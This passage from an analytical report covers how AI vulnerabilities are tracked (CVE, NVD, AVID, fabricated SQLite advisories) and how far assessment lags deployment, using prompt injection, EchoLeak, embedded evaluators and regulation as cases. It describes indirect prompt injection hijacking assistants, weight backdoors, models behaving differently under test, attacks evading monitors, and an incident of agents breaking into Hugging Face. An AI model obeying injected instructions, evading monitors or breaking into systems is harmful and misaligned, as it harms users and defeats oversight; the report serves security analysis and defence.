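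There is less evidence about prompt injection. GCVE shows CISA's assessments for nine recent records tagged CWE-1427. CISA recorded no exploitation for any, though someone had published a demonstration for one. But it made each assessment within three days of the record's publication, before attackers had much time to act. Security teams may also fail to notice these attacks.

### Databases made for AI

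The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts flaws that CVE would not, because it covers ethics and performance as well as security. One of its reports describes a sentiment analysis model that gave different ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was made, depending on the country named. This flaw doesn't involve an attack, but it would matter to a company that used the model to sort reviews.

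AVID is small. In March 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counted 40 vulnerabilities on AVID's website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It also counted ten reports of specific cases, two from 2025 and the rest from 2023 or earlier. The survey takes the two recent reports as a sign that the project is still active, but a company looking for known flaws in its mail assistant would find little there about agents.

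The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is much larger. According to the survey, it held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. It covers actual and near harm, whatever the cause. Examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Contributors can also record an attacker's intent or the technical cause of a failure, but these fields are optional and often empty, so an analyst cannot count prompt injection incidents just by filtering the database. The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are more useful for that purpose, though there are far fewer of them.

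A third kind of database lists suspicious model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) used Protect AI's database, which had flagged 16,977 models by January 2026. The database covers files that run hidden code when a program loads them, unsafe operations that run when the model is used, and backdoors made by altering a model's architecture. A backdoor hidden only in the learned weights, the kind that TrojAI's detectors looked for, would not fit any of these categories. The total isn't comparable to a count of CVEs, because each entry is a model and many models may contain the same malicious code.

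### Missing and duplicate records

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, the flaw may get no identifier, as under OpenAI's policy, and customers may never hear about it. Open-source projects have to tell users to upgrade, so their flaws are more likely to become public. This may be one reason research on AI vulnerabilities concentrates on open-source tools, even though many people use AI through hosted products.

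Vendors also receive reports that they never publish. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that attacks on models made up 41 percent of the AI-specific flaws named in vendors' reporting policies, the largest share of any group. Vendors therefore ask for reports of flaws that seldom appear in CVE. Competition organisers keep most successful attacks secret too.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues searched three databases for flaws in their 230 components and got 3,790 records, but only 2,888 were left after they merged those that described the same flaw. Adding up the three totals would have overstated the number of flaws by almost a third.

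Dates are unreliable as well. The record for a prompt injection flaw in Context7, a tool that supplies documentation to coding agents, gives 5 March 2026 as the date the flaw became public, but the record appeared in August. A count by publication date would put the flaw in the wrong half of the year. In November, MITRE acknowledged that 87 percent of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027.

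### NIST's backlog

NIST once aimed to analyse every CVE record in NVD. Submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and a backlog began building in early 2024. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but could not catch up (NIST, 2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

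Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised three groups of flaws: those in CISA's KEV catalogue, those in software used by the federal government, and those in software that meets a federal definition of "critical" (The Hacker News, 2026). Other new records still appear in NVD, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It has also set aside the backlog from before 1 March, though users can ask it to process a particular record. If the organisation that issued a record has scored the flaw, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score. NVD's disagreement with GitLab over CVE-2024-3303 would probably not have become visible under this rule.

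Many AI tools are small open-source projects. NIST may not analyze a flaw in one of them until attackers have exploited it, unless the software runs at a federal agency or counts as critical.

Data were already missing before the change. In January 2026, Girnus and colleagues had no severity score for 2,829 of their 6,086 records. They used only version 3 of CVSS, so some of these flaws may have had a version 4 score. Only 664 records had a weakness type, so their ranking of the most common weaknesses, led by cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in someone else's browser), is based on 11 percent of the records.

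In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise NVD. Its 30 questions covered the use of AI and automation (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September, CISA set out a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### Invented flaws

A flaw can get an identifier without anyone checking that it exists. In July 2026, advisories for dozens of supposed flaws appeared in a new GitHub repository, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database engine. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that researchers at the software company JFrog reviewed 55 of the advisories and found that 54 were fabricated.

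The JFrog team compared the claims in six of the SQLite advisories with the source code. They also built the software and ran the supplied demonstrations, none of which caused a crash. One advisory cited line 3,555 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another placed the flaw in a function that did not exist in the version it named. Berger believes that a language model wrote the advisories, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, but the case against the advisories does not depend on who or what wrote them.

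All six had severity scores of 7.5 or more in NVD, and three were rated critical. On 31 July, MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that MITRE and most other organisations that assign identifiers for other people's code use an "honor system". They often lack the money or technical details to check a report themselves. One contributor to the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE demanded validation to remove a record but not to create one.

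SQLite is not an AI product, but someone could file false records about one in the same way. Adding 54 false records to Trend Micro's 6,086 would make almost no difference to the total, but if they were all tagged CWE-1427, they would outnumber the existing records with that tag by nearly three to one.

### Counts and risk

The number of records depends heavily on how hard people look for flaws. Trend Micro's annual count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, an increase it attributes to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. AI has since made searching much easier. *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, found that the number of records crediting a language model as the finder grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that the CVE total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by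 mid-November, compared with Trend Micro's count of 48,164 for the whole of 2025.

This growth has already made part of Trend Micro's forecast out of date. Girnus and colleagues expected 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records in 2026 and thought these could exceed 5 percent of the total. But 5 percent of 100,000 records is 5,000. If their forecast for the number of AI-related records is right, AI's share will fall to 3.6 percent or less, even though the number will be the highest ever.

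They also interpret the growing number of flaws in applications as a sign that attackers are following AI into production. The records do not support this, because they show where people have found and disclosed flaws, and most of those people may be researchers rather than attackers. Nearly half of Trend Micro's scored records are high or critical, but *SoK* reports that the share among CVEs in general was 46 percent in 2025, so by this measure flaws in AI products are about as severe as any others.

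Individual records are more useful than totals. A company that runs LiteLLM can use them to find out which versions to replace, and the KEV catalogue shows that it should do so quickly. The common types of flaw also show developers that they should check how their software loads model files and handles generated code.

A company can't estimate a product's risk from its number of CVE records alone, because the records don't show how many organisations use the product or how often attackers succeed against them. A mail assistant with thirty records and an active bug bounty programme could be safer than one that has no records because nobody outside its vendor has tested it.

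## How far does assessment lag behind deployment?

Companies often start using an AI product before anyone outside the vendor has assessed it, and occasionally before its main weakness has a name. The dates of deployment and assessment give a rough measure of the delay. Prompt injection is a good example because it is documented from the first private report to a government index of attacks on agents.

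### A timeline for prompt injection

The AI safety company Preamble privately reported a weakness in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt the same day, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The public learned of it four months later, on 11 September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, obeyed instructions in the text instead. The programmer Willison (2022) named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days after that, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users flooded it with prompt injections.

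Willison initially hoped developers would let programmers pass instructions and data to a model separately, as they can with a database. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models. David C reached a similar conclusion in December 2025.

In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. The May 2023 revision warned that a malicious message could spread like a worm through assistants that read and send email. It listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the new products and argued that safety evaluation had not kept up with them. Aim Security reported EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft 20 months after that revision.

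The table sets the main steps beside OpenAI's releases.

| Date | Step | Months since naming | OpenAI releases since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names prompt injection | 0 | GPT-3 already on sale |
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues attack deployed applications | 5 | ChatGPT |
| January 2024 | NIST's taxonomy covers prompt injection | 16 | GPT-4 |
| November 2024 | MITRE adds CWE-1427 | 26 | GPT-4o |
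| April 2026 | MITRE adds a CWE view for AI products | 43 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 |
| November 2026 | NIST drafts an index of attacks on agents | 50 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

(The last column leaves out many smaller releases.)

MITRE's own process took only five of the 26 months before the CWE entry was published, according to the entry's history. The other 21 months passed before anyone submitted it. The April 2026 release gathered existing weaknesses so that people could find them. It contained no new ones, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

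Developers could read about prompt injection before CWE listed it. OWASP had a page on it by October 2023, and MITRE's CWE entry cites that page. But finding out how badly a weakness affects particular products is much harder than describing it. CAISI published its tests of agent hijacking in simulated workplaces in January 2025, 28 months after Willison's post.

### Releases and adoption

Between April and November 2026, OpenAI released at least four versions of its main model, or about one every 2.3 months. NIST published editions of its taxonomy in January 2024 and March 2025, and a draft of the next edition 20 months later. A taxonomy doesn't need to change with every model, since the cause of prompt injection is the same in GPT-6.2 Astra as it was in GPT-3. Test results go out of date much faster. Microsoft took five months to fully repair EchoLeak, or about two of OpenAI's release intervals.

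Agents spread before there was much guidance on securing them. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a McKinsey survey from the summer of that year, 23 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said they were experimenting with one. NIST's taxonomy at the time barely covered agents. The survey figures are managers' own reports, collected by a consultancy that advises on AI, and are more than a year old. They also don't show how many of the agents read text from strangers.

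In January 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to secure agents. It wrote in the Federal Register that organisations had "begun to implement" controls such as restricting an agent's permissions. It received more than 80 substantive replies in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026). Tests for some agent risks may not arrive until 2027, two years after EchoLeak was disclosed. MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, has drafted a catalogue of 25 privacy risks from agents and aims to have benchmarks based on it that year, according to *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

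A vendor may test a product but publish little about the testing. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it mostly referred readers to the system card for a different product, an agent from July, for information about prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called the lack of detail his biggest complaint about the launch. OpenAI's head of security posted a longer explanation a day or so later, when people were already using the browser.

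### Is anyone looking systematically?

On 9 April 2024, Edmon Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that Oak Ridge had founded its AI security centre to work on problems that "nobody is truly systematically looking at". Begoli meant the harm that AI might do and how to protect AI systems from exploitation. Begoli compared this to the early internet, when companies hurried to connect everything with little worry about what criminals might later invent.

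The remark was too strong if taken literally, because IARPA had been testing backdoor detectors since 2019, Sandia had published its assessment method, and NIST had issued its taxonomy three months earlier. The director of a new research centre also has a reason to stress how little others have done. But Begoli's colleague Amir Sadovnik gave a similar account of testing and red teaming, saying "I don't think we're there yet," according to GovCIO Media's *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*.

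The remark is now clearly out of date for leading models, since the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and Gray Swan have all tested many of them. It is more accurate for whole systems in use. Neither Sandia nor Oak Ridge has published a complete assessment of a named product, and DARPA still describes the operational risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. In April 2026, MITRE also wrote that research on underlying weaknesses, as opposed to attacks, was "still in the early stages".

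A company with a mail assistant can find good evidence about the underlying model but almost none about the assistant as installed. Some of the best assessments may be secret, so governments and large vendors probably know more than the public record shows.

### Why testing falls behind

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not examine what the model had done inside the company during development, or whether the company's monitors covered every place it was running. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face. Apollo argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so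 testing the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but its point about timing doesn't depend on who does it.

There are also too few specialists. Begoli recalled that in 2017 perhaps two or three people were thinking about data poisoning. The field is far larger now, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory still says that finding AI vulnerabilities has taken considerable intellectual effort, which is partly why it built Photon. Independence requirements reduce the supply further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. One non-profit, METR, now has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations qualify.

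An assessment can be out of date soon after it is finished. MITRE's entry on prompt injection advises developers to run each test several times, because results vary, and to retest whenever they use a new model or update an existing one. A company that followed this advice with OpenAI's main models would have repeated its tests at least four times between April and November 2026. A company that rents a mail assistant may not know when the vendor has changed the model.

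The number of combinations is a harder problem. Suppose the mail assistant can run on three models and has ten optional tools, each either on or off. It then has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 configurations, not counting differences in the documents it can read. At one day per configuration, testing them all would take more than eight years. The model's developer has not seen the company's tools, the tool suppliers have not seen each other's, and the company may not have tested any of them together.

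Software testers avoid testing every configuration by choosing a small set in which every pair of settings appears at least once, because most ordinary bugs depend on only one or two settings. For ten tools that can each be on or off, six configurations are enough. Testing these would show whether a tool that reads web pages becomes dangerous when combined with one that sends email. It could miss an attack that needs three or more conditions, as EchoLeak did, and testers would still have to try many attacks on each configuration.

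Guidance has also had gaps in covering combinations of AI systems. In December 2025, NIST released a draft guide to AI and cybersecurity. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni objected that it left out systems in which one AI directs another (SiliconANGLE, 2025). NIST's new draft index of attacks on agents may fill some of this gap.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. In 2026, a misconfiguration caused some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to reach real outside systems, as the company acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

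### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Under the publication rules described in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

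Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, so the redactions don't show what would happen to a report on vulnerabilities. Such a report could be harder to publish, because details that would help outsiders check it might also help attackers.

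OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

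OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned work.

These arrangements address late access but do less about untested combinations, because the Apollo and Transluce projects concern what a model does of its own accord. Neither is designed to test whether a stranger's email can hijack a customer's assistant. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Another team will struggle to repeat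 METR's findings if they depend on a private laptop and a redacted document.

### Audits and legal duties

Leading AI companies agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before there are common standards to audit against. Those standards will largely determine whether auditors have to look for prompt injection or poisoned data, and whether customers will see the results.

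The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test capable agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices include checking that monitors work, verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident, and informing the government and anyone affected. They are meant for control incidents, which by definition involve no attacker, so a hijacked mail assistant would fall under ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

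Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would add:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would not have to bring any particular vulnerability below a fixed level.
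- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would put an assessment ahead of deployment, though only for the model and not for each product later built on it.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

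The liability rule could help the company with the mail assistant the most, because it would give developers a reason to look for vulnerabilities that no regulator had listed. But a court might have to decide whether an action counts as unintended if an attacker asked for it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release seven or eight more models in that time.

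Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act names data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that developers must address where appropriate. An ordinary mail assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The high-risk provisions were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. The Act does not mention prompt injection by name, although the EU adopted it in 2024, nearly two years after Willison's post.

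A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers vulnerabilities in software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. This rule would not have required a warning about EchoLeak, because no attacker is known to have exploited it.

The UK relies more on voluntary measures, such as its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which tells developers to test systems before release and to treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. This directly addresses the problem of models that change. UK data protection law does require organisations that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly. This would apply to most companies with a mail assistant, though they can decide which tests are appropriate.

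### What only deployment reveals

Some delay may be unavoidable, because people find many flaws only by using a product. Goodside and Willison could study GPT-3 because OpenAI sold access to it, and Aim Security found EchoLeak in an assistant that companies were already using. Real deployments also contain combinations of tools and documents that no laboratory has reproduced. This is another reason for the continuous monitoring that NIST recommends.

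Monitoring can find attacks that testing misses. Suppose, as an illustration, that one email in 100,000 contains an attack that works on an AI email assistant. A test with 1,000 typical emails would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. If the assistant handles 10 million emails a day, it receives about 100 of these attacks daily, and a monitor that catches one in ten would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

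But on average, nine attacks would succeed before that first alarm. Releasing the product to fewer customers would not change this number. With 10,000 emails a day, the assistant would meet one attack every ten days, and the first alarm would take about 100 days to arrive, again after an average of nine successes. The benefit of a small release comes later. If the repair took 150 days, as EchoLeak's roughly did, the large deployment would meet 15,000 more attacks in that time and the small one would meet 15. (Real attackers would probably pay more attention to the larger product, which would widen the difference.)

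To reduce the nine early successes, the vendor needs a better monitor or a test designed to find attacks, since typical emails are a poor test. How much those successes matter depends on what they do. An employee can correct a misleading summary, but nobody can recall a contract that has reached a competitor. A vendor could therefore reasonably release a feature that only summarises mail and rely on monitoring to improve it, but do much more thorough testing before releasing one that sends mail.

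Monitoring also works badly for the flaws that are hardest to notice. An attack that leaves no sign in the assistant's answer, like those in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, may never raise an alarm. A backdoor may not raise one until someone triggers it, and TrojAI found no reliable way to detect a backdoor in a large language model before then. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how most people use it or withdraw downloaded copies, so copies with a flaw found after release may stay in use for years.
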